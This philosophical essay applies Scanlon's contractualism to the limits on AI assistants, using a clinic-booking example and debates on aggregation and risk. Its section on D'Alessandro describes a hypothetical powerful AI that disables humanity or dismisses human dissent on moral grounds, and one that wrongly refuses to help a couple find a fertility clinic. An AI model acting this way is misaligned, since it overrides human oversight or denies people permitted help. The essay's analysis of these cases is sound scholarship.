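His devotion still has some effect on the limits. Most people have a religion, a family or some work they organise their lives around, so anyone has a generic reason to want room for such things. A principle that allowed officials to pull down private shrines would burden the man heavily, and he could reasonably reject it. His faith therefore gives him a strong claim to be left alone, but the strength of his feelings does not turn this into a claim on other people's money.

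The case for an objective standard is open to challenge. Scanlon's main evidence in 1975 was that subjective standards give results that strike people as badly wrong, and that people seem to use objective ones in practice. He admitted that the reasons for doing so looked inconclusive and possibly circular. His later theory gives a better reason. If people have to justify principles to one another, someone who says "I want it very much" has not explained why the others should bear the burden. A committed preferentist can answer that the strength of the desire is exactly the explanation they need. The two sides then disagree about what justification is, and the monument example can't resolve that disagreement.

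Urgency also depends on more than how much good the help would do. Parfit thinks that the worse off people are, the stronger their grounds for rejecting a principle, and he urges Scanlon to give this more weight. Scanlon had already accepted something similar for pain. Someone in severe pain may have a stronger claim to a little relief than someone with a mild ache has to a lot of relief. At the clinic, a patient with constant back pain might have a better claim to an early slot than one with a slight rash, even if the doctor could cure the rash and only ease the pain.

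### When the user has an emergency

Suppose the user develops a high fever a few days after an operation, and the calendar is full. Anyone in her condition could reasonably reject a principle that kept every booking fixed, because waiting might seriously harm her, while a patient who gave up a slot would only have a routine check-up delayed by a day or two. So the principle needs an exception for people who cannot safely wait. In most clinics, her assistant could use that exception honestly by reporting the fever and asking for an urgent slot. If the booking system had no way to report an emergency and no other help was within reach, even the ban on false names might need an exception. Scanlon says much the same about promises, which may not bind when breaking one is the only way to help someone in serious need.

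A healthy user who desperately wants to keep Thursday free for tennis might also ask for an exception for patients who want a slot badly enough. The other patients could reasonably reject it, because it would let her go ahead of a sick man who has learned not to make a fuss, and she could do it again next week by wanting something else just as badly.

Scanlon doubts that anyone can say in advance exactly how serious a need must be, so he treats many principles as schemas. A schema identifies the kind of reason that can justify an exception, but leaves people to judge whether the reason is sufficient in a given case. This is awkward for developers who want to code a fixed threshold. It also leaves room for cheating, since people can exaggerate symptoms as easily as desires. But a nurse can check for a fever by taking the patient's temperature, and whether the fever is dangerous does not depend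 on how the patient feels about it.

### Limits that come from a bargain

The procedure assumes that each person's reasons count whether or not anyone needs her cooperation. Theories based on bargaining drop this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them *contractarian*, traces them to Thomas Hobbes, and names David Gauthier as their most prominent modern defender. On these theories, morality consists of the forms of cooperation that benefit self-interested people, and each person accepts some limits because the others do.

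Some patients have difficulty speaking and need twice the usual time with a doctor. They take up two slots but bring the clinic no extra income. If the clinic, the AI companies and the other patients bargained over a booking system, they might all do better with one that lets assistants book only single slots. The patients who need longer would have little to bargain with. Under the contractualist test, however, they can reasonably reject that system, because a visit too short for them to explain what is wrong may be useless to them, while longer visits would make each of the other patients wait only somewhat longer.

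People can also lose protection under theories that don't involve bargaining power. According to Scanlon, Gerald Gaus holds that a principle is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by his own standards, to prefer it to having no principle on the matter. These standards may include moral views that others think mistaken, as long as they are intelligible. Scanlon points out that one citizen who believes certain people deserve no help could then block any duty to help them. Gaus thinks respect for persons requires this test, because otherwise people would have to obey rules that their own values give them no reason to accept. Scanlon asks whether the test respects the people whose need that citizen dismisses.

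These theories differ in whether justification is *interactive*, to use Scanlon's word. In his theory, whether my objection to a principle is good enough depends on other people's reasons for wanting that principle. In Gaus's and Gauthier's theories, other people's reasons affect what is justified to me only if I care about those people or their behaviour affects me. Companies have more incentive to agree to bargained limits, but that matters only for enforcement and doesn't weaken the patients' objection.

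Justification to each person also leaves a gap, because Scanlon's theory covers only beings who can have reasons to accept or reject moral standards. Someone else has to raise objections for a baby, and perhaps for an adult with a severe cognitive disability, and Scanlon has suggested imagining a trustee who does this. Beaudry argues in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that the contract tradition at best needs to be supplemented by ideals of trusteeship and benevolence, and at worst helps to oppress disabled people. Animals fall outside Scanlon's theory, though he thinks their suffering gives people moral reasons of another kind. An assistant whose limits came only from the contractualist test would therefore have no limit on cruelty to animals that existed for the animals' own sake.

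### People with unusual needs

Generic reasons come from types of situation, so they may leave out people in rare situations. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner who has traced her before by phoning clinics has an excellent reason to book under a false name. But if the list of standpoints contains only patients with assistants, patients without slots, and staff, nobody on it has her objection, and the ban goes through.

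The remedy is to describe the standpoints more finely. Anyone whose safety depends on staying hidden has reason to want a way to see a doctor without giving her name. The trouble this causes the staff is small compared with the danger she is in. She can therefore reject a flat ban on false names in favour of a principle that allows one slot under an alias, preferably with the clinic's knowledge. This principle doesn't help the user who wants several slots to choose from. It does show that the original description of the standpoints at the clinic was a little crude, because the other patients object to slots held for people who don't exist, and false names are just the usual way of holding them.

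It makes no difference that few patients are in hiding. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) notes that generic reasons, as Scanlon defines them, are not statistical, so there can be a generic reason for complaint even if only a few of the people in a standpoint would have grounds to complain.

But it is hard to say where the refining should stop. One patient works nights, another works nights and is free only on Thursday afternoons, and a third works nights and can't stand mornings. Somewhere in this series a need becomes a taste, and if every taste got its own standpoint, the test would become a comparison of individual desires. Scanlon's definition does not draw a clear line, because it counts people's aims, as well as their abilities and circumstances, as sources of generic reasons.

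A workable rule might be that a standpoint may include facts such as night work, and broad aims such as raising a child, but not how strongly the person feels. Each exception also makes a principle harder to follow and rely on, so it has to spare somebody a burden heavy enough to justify that loss to everyone else. An exception for the woman in hiding easily meets this test, but one for the man who can't stand mornings doesn't. Many cases fall between these two and are hard to judge, such as a patient with a phobia who can bear to see only one particular doctor.

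Martin argues that if a particular employee has reasons very different from those of employees in general, her actual reasons should count. If generic reasons only substitute for facts that nobody can find out, an assistant would need them less as it learned more about its user. On Ashford's reading, peculiar preferences would stay excluded however much the assistant learned, because their exclusion never depended on ignorance. The two-tier design needs something like Ashford's reading. There is also a practical argument for it. An assistant knows far more about its user than about the strangers in the queue, so if it described her situation in detail and theirs only roughly, it would tend to favour her in every comparison.

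### Is the test circular or redundant?

Many philosophers have suspected that the test adds nothing to an explanation of why an act is wrong. Judith Thomson gave the best-known version of this objection in 1990, using the example of torturing babies for fun. The act is plainly wrong, and its cruelty gives anyone a reason to reject a principle that permits it, so it seems pointless to add that the act is wrong because people could reject the principle. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counted seventeen philosophers who had made similar objections since Scanlon's book came out. In the appointment example, one could say that false names are wrong because they are lies, without mentioning the test.

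Parfit adds that if "wrong" simply means "forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula is a "concealed tautology". He suggests saying instead that failing the test *makes* an act wrong in other senses, such as being an act that the agent cannot justify to others and has reason to regret. Scanlon has accepted that he can drop the claim to define wrongness without losing much else.

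Contractualists answer the charge of circularity by restricting what may count as an objection. A patient may object that he could not get an appointment, but not that the booking was wrong, because that is what the test has to establish. Rights cannot be the starting point either. Scanlon says that defending Grey's keeping his organ on the ground that people have a right to their organs would explain nothing, since contractualism is supposed to explain why people have such rights. Where an objection uses a loaded word like "cruel", Suikkanen would replace the word with the physical or psychological damage it refers to, and compare that damage with the other side's reasons.

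Objections must also be personal. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall asks what makes something a ground for rejecting a principle, and imagines a utilitarian who finds it self-evidently rational to promote the greatest good. This utilitarian would presumably want to reject any principle that lowered the total good. Scanlon's restriction to personal objections rules this out, because a lower total does not happen to anyone in particular.

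Critics reply that the moral judgement is still there, hidden in the decision about whose burden is heavier. Suikkanen answers that this decision draws on people's sense of what they have reason to want in their own lives, which is not yet a sense of right and wrong. The decision can also be corrected. People who say that a duty to help strangers would take over their lives may have forgotten that taxes and fire departments can provide much of the help. And someone who calls his own two-day wait a serious burden must say the same of other people's.

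Scanlon himself is less confident. He now says that whether an interest is even relevant to a decision is, broadly speaking, a moral question. He also allows that judgements about which reasons suffice can be less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain. So the test itself depends on moral judgements, and some of the circularity probably can't be removed. This is less of a problem for a developer than for a philosopher, because the developer needs a procedure that makes her consider every standpoint, not a definition of wrongness. If she already knows that an action is wrong, as with torture, she can skip the procedure.

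The redundancy objection is weakest where a single act harms nobody. Suikkanen's example is a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Making false bookings in an empty week is similar. In these cases the principle is not redundant, because it forbids an act that the reasons in the particular case would not rule out.

*Generic Moral Grounding* argues that this success creates a new problem. If a principle applies even in cases that lack the reasons for it, that needs explaining. In an example the paper takes from Scanlon, a mother promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want one, but says nothing to spare her mother's feelings. Promises bind because people want assurance, and the daughter has no use for this assurance. Scanlon concluded that if the mother found out, her daughter could not insist on the machine. *Generic Moral Grounding* disagrees. The daughter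 can release her mother from the promise by saying she doesn't want the machine, but the mother is still bound if she hears this from a neighbour, because the neighbour may be mistaken or the daughter may have changed her mind.

The proposed explanation is that people have an interest in deciding for themselves what to care about. Most people who receive a promise have reason to care whether the promisor keeps it, so anyone who receives one can reasonably expect room to care. The daughter has not used that room, but the principle still protects her interest in having it. The same reasoning applies when someone secretly reads another person's diary and finds only notes on the weather. The diary contains nothing private, but its owner was entitled to decide whether anyone else should read it.

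This also affects what an assistant may do with its guesses about other people. A patient who doesn't mind waiting can give up his slot by telling the clinic. If the assistant infers from his past behaviour that he wouldn't mind, it is in much the same position as the neighbour with news about the sewing machine. Its guess may be right, but the patient has not had the chance to say no.

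## Small harms and small risks spread over many people

If an assistant wrongly guesses that a patient won't mind waiting, that patient loses an afternoon. But the same model serves millions of people, so a tendency to guess like this will show up in every clinic where its users book appointments. A model's dispositions therefore work like general policies, even if nobody chose them as policies.

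In one way this suits contractualism. When someone asks what would happen if everybody held slots under false names, she is usually imagining something that her own choice won't bring about. A developer who releases a model with that habit does bring it about, so the developer's answer to the same question is close to a forecast.

Many of these harms also appear only at scale. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that assistants aligned purely with their users could worsen collective action problems, because they give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the social norms and worries about reputation that usually restrain them. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand on public services to AI.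 Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions don't prove that AI was the cause. But the attributions fit a familiar pattern in which individually legitimate requests together overwhelm the office that has to answer them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when an AI system imposes minimal costs on outsiders, little is lost if people cannot agree on shared standards and each run a system for their own goals. But a cost that looks minimal in one conversation may not be minimal when it is repeated across millions of users. Contractualism has difficulty with such costs because it compares people one at a time and because it is unclear how it should treat harms that might not happen.

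### The transmitter room

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, someone would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

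As with the humiliating video, the viewers can't add their objections together, even if there are a million of them. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities compares Jones's shocks with the most that any one viewer would lose, which is a quarter of an hour of a football match.

Not everyone shares the intuition. In the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) could imagine some Harvard philosophers acting at once but doubted that most people would agree.

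Comparing people one at a time is harder to defend when both sides face something terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person would suffer longest, so this comparison favours sparing him and letting the million suffer.

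Contractualists have a partial remedy. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with one swimmer on the first and five on the second. If she tosses a coin, each of the extra swimmers can complain that she is acting as if he were not there. Scanlon uses this kind of argument to let numbers break ties between equally strong claims. Rethink Priorities thinks the argument probably extends to unequal claims, so that one ought to save a large enough number of people from paraplegia rather than one person from death. It would not extend to papercuts, which are too trivial to count against a death at all. On this view, called limited aggregation, smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if they are reasonably close to it in seriousness.

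### Three minutes of a stranger's time

Suppose a stamp collector's AI assistant can message a thousand strangers to ask whether they have old letters in the attic. This saves him two hours of searching and takes three minutes of each stranger's time. Together the strangers lose 50 hours, but if we compare him with each stranger separately, his two hours outweigh the stranger's three minutes.

But the test applies to principles, and this one would let any user do this for any small purpose. If 10 million users each did it once a month, and the messages went to 100 million people, each of those people would receive 100 messages a month and lose five hours. Any of them could reasonably reject a principle that takes five hours from them to save someone else two. This argument adds up the effects on one person, not across people, and contractualism has always allowed that.

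Now suppose that only 100,000 stamp collectors want to do this. Each stranger gets one message a month, so the comparison is again between a stranger's loss of three minutes and a collector's gain of two hours. The practice passes, even though the strangers together still lose 25 times as much time as the collectors gain. But if a hundred hobbies of the same size were each permitted on these grounds, everyone would again lose five hours a month. So the principle has to be applied to all the uses that draw on the same people's time together, rather than to one hobby at a time.

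If the stamp collectors are the only ones, a strict contractualist must let them continue. Limited aggregation gives a better answer. Two hours of searching and three minutes of reading are both minor burdens, so the number of people affected can count, but no number of viewers can outweigh Jones's shocks, which are far more serious than anything that happens to a viewer. A designer who wants limits on this sort of nuisance has good reason to prefer limited aggregation, though it requires judging how similar in seriousness burdens must be before numbers count.

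A shared model can also harm the same people every time. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss what happens if all employers rank applicants with one algorithm. They report Kathleen Creel's argument that the applicants it shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject the whole system if an alternative would shut out fewer people without adding much burden. Creel suggests that individual firms add some randomness to their choices. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

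That reply works for jobs because each person fills only one. It works less well for an assistant that recommends plumbers. If everyone uses the same model and it ranks one plumber last, she may lose nearly all her customers. Several different models would probably have spread the lost business among several plumbers.

### A one-in-a-million risk of death

Suppose an assistant answers medical questions for 100 million people and saves each of them an hour a year of waiting on the telephone. Its advice is usually good, but each user has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying because of a mistake. The expected number of deaths is

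$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

a year. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that nobody dies is about $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. The alternative is an assistant that refuses medical questions, which costs each user the hour. (Assume that the refusals themselves don't kill anybody.)

On the *ex ante* view, one judges a principle by each person's prospects beforehand. A user with 40 years to live has about 350,000 hours left. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is equivalent to losing about 21 minutes, and she gains an hour in return. Every user's prospects improve, so none can reasonably reject the principle that permits the medical advice.

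The *ex post* view is instead based on the burdens people will actually bear. About 100 people will lose decades of life, while nobody would lose more than an hour if the assistant refused. The principle therefore fails, and would still fail if the assistant were far more useful, as long as no single user gained anything comparable to a life.

Scanlon took the ex post view in his 1998 book, but without modification that view would forbid driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. He would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and no one else would lose as much from a ban as he lost from the cars. The unmodified view would also leave an assistant with 100 million users almost no latitude, because among that many people someone will have a fatal accident while following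 its recipes or directions.

Scanlon has since changed his mind and, according to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), credits an early version of an article by Johann Frick. Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless we act. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand would die. Suppose we cared only about one child, Ann, and rated full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The riskier vaccine would have an expected value of 9.99 for her and the safer one 8, so we would choose the riskier one. The same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that we can justify the riskier vaccine to all of them, since it was the best choice for each as far as anyone could tell.

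### Known and unknown victims

Rüger finds this argument tempting but rejects it with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, leaving 25 people slightly but permanently disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is where. If disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should then let him kill. Rüger can't see how opaque glass could make that right, and thinks the view permits the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid.

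Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, looks for a position in between. He starts from Michael Otsuka's case, in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen either by a method that causes one known man to lose his leg or by releasing a dust cloud over 40 million Californians. The dust would kill exactly one of them, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, so each Californian seems to face only a tiny risk. But the person with the predisposition already exists and would be certain to die, and Steuwer argues that this person's complaint should count in full. If a truly random roulette wheel in the sky determined the victim instead, no particular person would already be certain to die, and he would discount the complaint.

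The medical assistant could kill people through mistakes scattered at random, or through a hidden flaw that makes it give fatal advice to the 100 users with a rare condition.

| How the 100 deaths come about | Ex ante (Frick) | Ex ante (Steuwer) | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes fall on users at random | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| A hidden flaw affects 100 users whom nobody can identify | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
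| The same flaw affects 100 users whom the developer can identify | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

The middle row matters most to a developer. Frick thinks it can be permissible to go ahead without knowing who the victims are if finding out would be unreasonably expensive. That is sensible for a vaccine in an emergency, but it makes a release easier to justify for a company that knows less about its own product. Steuwer's version gives the company a stronger reason to look for the flaw, but it depends on a distinction between real chance and ignorance. That distinction is unclear for software, which usually draws its "random" numbers from a deterministic generator.

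Another problem with the ex ante view is that it gives the same answer as adding up everyone's gains and losses when everybody faces the same risks and benefits. In the medical example, the users together gain about 11,400 years of time and lose about 4,000 years of life, so a utilitarian would permit the advice too. The view also has difficulty justifying risks to people who get nothing in return, such as an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and rejects air travel. Contractualists can reply that he benefits from a more general principle that leaves people free to live as they choose, even when this puts small risks on others. A pedestrian who never uses an AI would have to accept the same justification for the risk from a self-driving car.

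*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation. If the medical assistant was justifiable to everyone beforehand, it is unclear what its maker owes the families of the 100 people who died. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that the view fits many cases of small, widespread risks but doubts that it can provide a complete ethics of risk.

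Frick agrees that his view needs supplementing. It favours rescuing one trapped miner over making a mine safer for the people who will work there, because he faces certain death and each of them faces only a small risk. But Frick thinks we should do the safety work if it would save 20 lives on average, and he appeals to a concern for overall well-being to explain why. Rüger calls this ad hoc and points out that defenders of the ex post view could use the same concern to permit the riskier vaccine.

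Some contractualists combine the two views. Two cases by Frances Kamm suggest why. Many people think a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Far fewer think it may forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if the five patients would die because she braked. A medical AI assistant could work in a similar way. Its developer may accept a tiny risk of error across all conversations, but if a user mentions a symptom that makes the usual advice dangerous for her, the assistant should not give her that advice just because it is good for people on average. The combined view has its own problem cases, but it leaves an assistant some latitude without letting it ignore a clear danger to a particular person.

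### D'Alessandro on moral but unsafe AI

These disputes become more serious if the AI is powerful enough to endanger everyone. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still be a threat to humanity. He considers contractualism and other deontological theories, on which the rightness of an act does not depend mainly on how good its results are.

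Most contractualist theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Every life contains some serious harm, and nobody consents to being born, so a few philosophers have concluded that it is wrong to have children. Not having children wrongs nobody, because people who never exist have no complaints. A powerful AI that accepted this argument might expect humans to use it to create vast numbers of new people, and might disable humanity first to avoid helping. If its principles ruled out force, it could try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to voluntary extinction.

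D'Alessandro argues that even if people would reject any principle that led to their extinction, the AI might not consider their rejection reasonable. An AI certain of its principles might dismiss human dissent as irrational.

D'Alessandro argues separately against strictly non-aggregative theories, on which a million deaths are no worse than one. Some defenders of these theories would choose between saving a smaller and a larger group by flipping a coin weighted by the size of each group. In a choice between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, this would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. Limited aggregation avoids this result because it lets deaths add up, but D'Alessandro notes that its safety still depends on the principles combined with it. He concludes that a powerful AI "aligned primarily" with one of these theories would be worryingly dangerous.

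The argument about childbirth is a weak objection to the two-tier design because it describes an AI whose goal is to reduce the amount of wrongdoing it takes part in. In a two-tier design, the user supplies the goals and the principles only rule out actions. If such an assistant wrongly decided that having children was impermissible, it would refuse to help a couple find a fertility clinic, which would be bad for them but would not threaten the species. A user could still ask it to campaign for human extinction, and the limits would then have to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. D'Alessandro thinks that distinction is hard to draw for an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion.

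He comes much closer to the two-tier design when he imagines an AI that does whatever its moral theory recommends unless this would break a safety rule, in which case it takes the best safe option. With the user's preferences in place of the moral theory, this is a two-tier design. He objects that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that could never take such a chance could never act. If it may take chances below some threshold, the rule gives no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold, yet an AI that has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing extinction must choose the thousand deaths. Any design with absolute limits has this problem, whether or not the limits come from contractualism.

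Contractualism also struggles to compare many small independent risks with a small risk of extinction. One project a user might propose gives each of the world's 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, so about 8,000 will die. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise harms nobody. Each person's risk of death is the same in both, so the ex ante view has trouble telling them apart. The ex post view may do worse and favor the project that risks extinction. Steuwer thinks its defenders should discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed. Someone is virtually certain to die in the first project, but probably nobody will in the second, so the complaint against the second would be discounted far more.

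Adding up expected deaths doesn't distinguish the two projects either, since the total is 8,000 in both cases. The second project is worse mainly because it could end everything that would have come later. A contractualist can say that living people have personal reasons to care about this, because they want their children and their work to outlast them. But those reasons also weaken as the probability falls. By similar reasoning, Rethink Priorities argues that ex ante contractualism usually favours buying malaria nets over slightly reducing the risk of extinction, although it concedes that the answer changes if the risk from AI is high enough and people can do enough to reduce it.

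Some contractualist proposals for AI depart from Scanlon here. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* assumes that the aim is mutual benefit, perhaps added up in a non-standard way, and predicts that different kinds of system will need different principles. On this view, an AI that runs a laboratory could have a much stricter limit on catastrophic risk than one that books appointments.

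A designer who prefers Scanlon's version can add a separate limit on catastrophic risk, since Scanlon never meant contractualism to cover the whole of morality. Several of D'Alessandro's reasons for putting safety first would support such a limit. For example, extinction is irreversible, and nobody can be certain that an AI's principles are correct or that it will apply them properly.

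## Why preferences decide within the limits

Once an assistant has ruled out using false names, it still has to choose between the first free slot and the cancellation list. It could pick the option it thinks is better for the patient's health, the one that does most for the other patients, or one at random. A two-tier design has it follow the patient's preference, and this needs a reason just as the limits did. The reason can't simply be that satisfying preferences is the goal, because that is the preferentist's premise.

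### Three reasons to want a choice

Scanlon's 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, begin with the example of ordering in a restaurant. A diner usually wants to choose her own meal because she will then probably get something she likes. This *instrumental* value of choice depends on circumstances. It is lower if she is drunk or trying to show off her French. If her friends know the cuisine better than she does, she may eat better by letting them order.

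If choice had only this value, preferences would carry less authority as assistants improved. A system that had tracked someone's meals for ten years might well order better for her than she would herself.

Choice also has *representative* value (the lectures call it "demonstrative"). Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, so that it reflects what he feels and remembers about her. People want to pick the pictures on their walls for similar reasons, even if an expert has better taste. This value can be negative too. Someone might prefer not to be the one who decides whether a friend or a stranger gets a job.

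Finally, choice has *symbolic* value. When adults normally make a decision for themselves, a person who isn't allowed to make it looks less than competent. A diner may order for herself, even if she gets a worse meal, to avoid showing her friends how little she knows about food. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* adds the example of teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. Better prediction doesn't reduce either of these values. If an assistant correctly predicted which present a man would buy his wife and ordered it without asking, he still wouldn't have chosen it.

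So far these are only reasons for a person to want a choice, and people differ in how much they want one. Some drivers resent a seat-belt buzzer, while Scanlon finds the loss of freedom trivial. Moral argument can't rest on each person's own valuation, so Scanlon bases it on a "normalized" value, a rough estimate that serves as a fair starting point. By this estimate, choosing one's own clothes and whom to live with is very important, and choosing what other people wear or eat is much less so. The normalized value is in effect a generic reason, and it helps explain why external preferences carry little authority even when harmless. Scanlon concludes that people may reasonably demand to shape their lives by choosing under reasonably good conditions, and that they can reject principles that deny them this when others could easily provide it.

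The conditions in which people can choose matter more than the act of choosing. If a gym announces that it is closing and will give away whatever is left in the lockers, a member who forgets his racquet can't complain, because he had a fair chance to collect it, even though he never decided to give it up. But a user who clicks "Agree" under pages of small print isn't bound by a clause that takes half her income, even though she chose to click. Similarly, a developer can't defend an assistant's bad behavior by saying that users could have turned it off in a setting five menus deep.

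Critics reply that having a choice can leave a person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a city that has to remove hazardous waste. If officials publish warnings, some people will climb the barriers out of curiosity and damage their lungs. If officials work in secret, fewer people will get hurt, but none of them will have had a warning. Contractualists answer that everyone has reason to want what happens to them to depend partly on their own choices. That is a good reason to publish the warnings, even though some people will get hurt because of them, but it doesn't settle how far an assistant should protect users from themselves.

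### Room for a life of one's own

Under a rival principle, assistants would always take whichever permitted action does the most good for everybody, but this could leave a user much worse off because small losses add up. It is hard to object to a single loss, as when the patient gives up a late-afternoon slot and a stranger who can't leave work early gains more than she loses. But an assistant may handle dozens of decisions a day. If it makes 20, and each takes ten minutes from her for someone else's greater benefit, she loses more than three hours a day.

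People also have strong reason, as Scanlon says, to want some parts of their lives to be generally off limits to other people's demands. Anyone could therefore reasonably reject a principle that required constant impartiality, whatever they wanted to do with their free time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, many moral theories require a juror or a hiring committee to be impartial, but not someone planning her own evening. The rules that let her follow her own preferences are themselves impartial because they give everyone the same freedom, so she is not granting herself a privilege. The philosopher Brian Barry distinguishes impartiality in everyday decisions from impartiality in the rules that govern them.

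Generic reasons justify the latitude, and a preference within it needs no further justification to other people. "I want it very much" was not a good enough answer to the people who would have to pay for the monument. But a patient who is asked why she waited for a particular doctor can answer "I like him" and leave it there. If pressed, she has to defend the principle that lets patients choose their doctors, not her liking for this one.

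The argument shows that there must be some latitude, but not how much. Under Scanlon's own Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when a slight or moderate sacrifice would prevent it. Ashford has argued that similar reasoning leads to a principle requiring great sacrifices, such as giving up most of one's income. Nagel suspects that, with the world as it is, the rich and the destitute could each reasonably reject any principle of aid.

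Even if Ashford is right, and much of what people do with their spare money is therefore wrong, it doesn't follow that their assistants should stop them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that owning something doesn't free a person from an obligation to give it away, and may mean only that others have no right to force her. An assistant is one of those others, and if it withheld help until its user had given enough to charity, its developer would be enforcing a disputed duty on millions of people, any of whom would have good reason to object. An assistant may therefore have to allow some choices that morality doesn't.

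### The request, the informed wish and the values behind them

People's preferences conflict with one another, so an assistant still has to know which ones to follow. Gabriel objected to informed preferences because a sadist could be well informed. This objection matters much less within the limits, because the principles already rule out sadistic preferences. Informed preferences are therefore a more serious candidate for the lower tier than for alignment as a whole.

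Suppose a patient asks for the first free slot, not knowing that her usual doctor has one two hours later. The assistant could do as she says, or book the later slot on the guess that she would want it if she knew. The value of choice favours correcting her mistake by telling her about the later slot, then letting her decide. Acting on the guess makes sense when she can't be reached and the slot is about to go, provided that the assistant can undo the booking and tells her afterwards.

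Even when an assistant asks users what they prefer, its wording partly determines their answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences in the course of stating them. In one classic experiment, people liked a treatment better when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, though the numbers were the same. An assistant can give both figures, but it can't count on the user having a single informed preference that is independent of the wording.

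Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. These layers can conflict, as when someone takes on extra work to support a family and finds that the hours are ruining family life. Preference matching does not determine which layer should take priority.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. This is sensible if the assistant reminds her of those values, but risky if it overrules her. A user might ask the assistant in January to keep her evenings free for her children, then tell it in March to accept a dinner with a client. It can mention the January instruction and then accept the dinner, since she may know exactly what she is giving up. Values matter more when a request is vague, because the assistant then has to fill the gaps.

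Most requests don't raise this difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when people buy groceries or plan a trip, they readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and that a single score can represent what they want well enough.

### Hard choices

Sometimes the assistant cannot find out which option the user prefers because neither is better. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this happens when options are *on a par*. In *Human in the Loop!*, she explains that such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and they are roughly as good as each other overall.

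A small improvement shows the difference between parity and equality. Suppose a patient can't rank a quick visit to a stranger above or below a two-week wait for a doctor she trusts. If the two were exactly equal, taking five pounds off the price of the quick visit would make it the better option, yet she still can't rank them. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang grants that one length or weight must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but denies that this is true of values.

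Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft proposal, uses a choice between two cups of tea to argue that the patient's difficulty need not come from failing to work out what she wants. Someone who has just tasted both cups has all the evidence there is about which is tastier, and may still find neither tastier, even after a slight improvement to one. The example is convincing for tea, but ignorance is much harder to rule out in choices between doctors or careers, where Chang's case rests partly on analogy.

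Most systems can recommend one option, recommend the other, or toss a coin. In the draft, Chang proposes a fourth output, which reports that the choice is hard and passes it to a person. In her example, a hiring system finds two candidates on a par. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and better in a team. The hiring committee might *commit* to productivity. The machine then raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead and uses the new weight for later applicants. Or the committee might *drift*, choosing Arun for good reasons but without endorsing productivity as what matters most. The machine then records the result and leaves its weights unchanged.

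Chang holds that a prediction of the committee's commitment, however accurate, can't replace the commitment itself. On her view, the commitment is what makes productivity matter more, so a machine acting on a prediction would give productivity extra weight before anything justified it. If the committee only pretended to commit, the machine would rank a slightly more productive applicant above someone who was really on a par with him. In an assistance game, by contrast, the robot needs the human because her behaviour carries information about $\theta$, and a robot that already knew $\theta$ could stop watching her.

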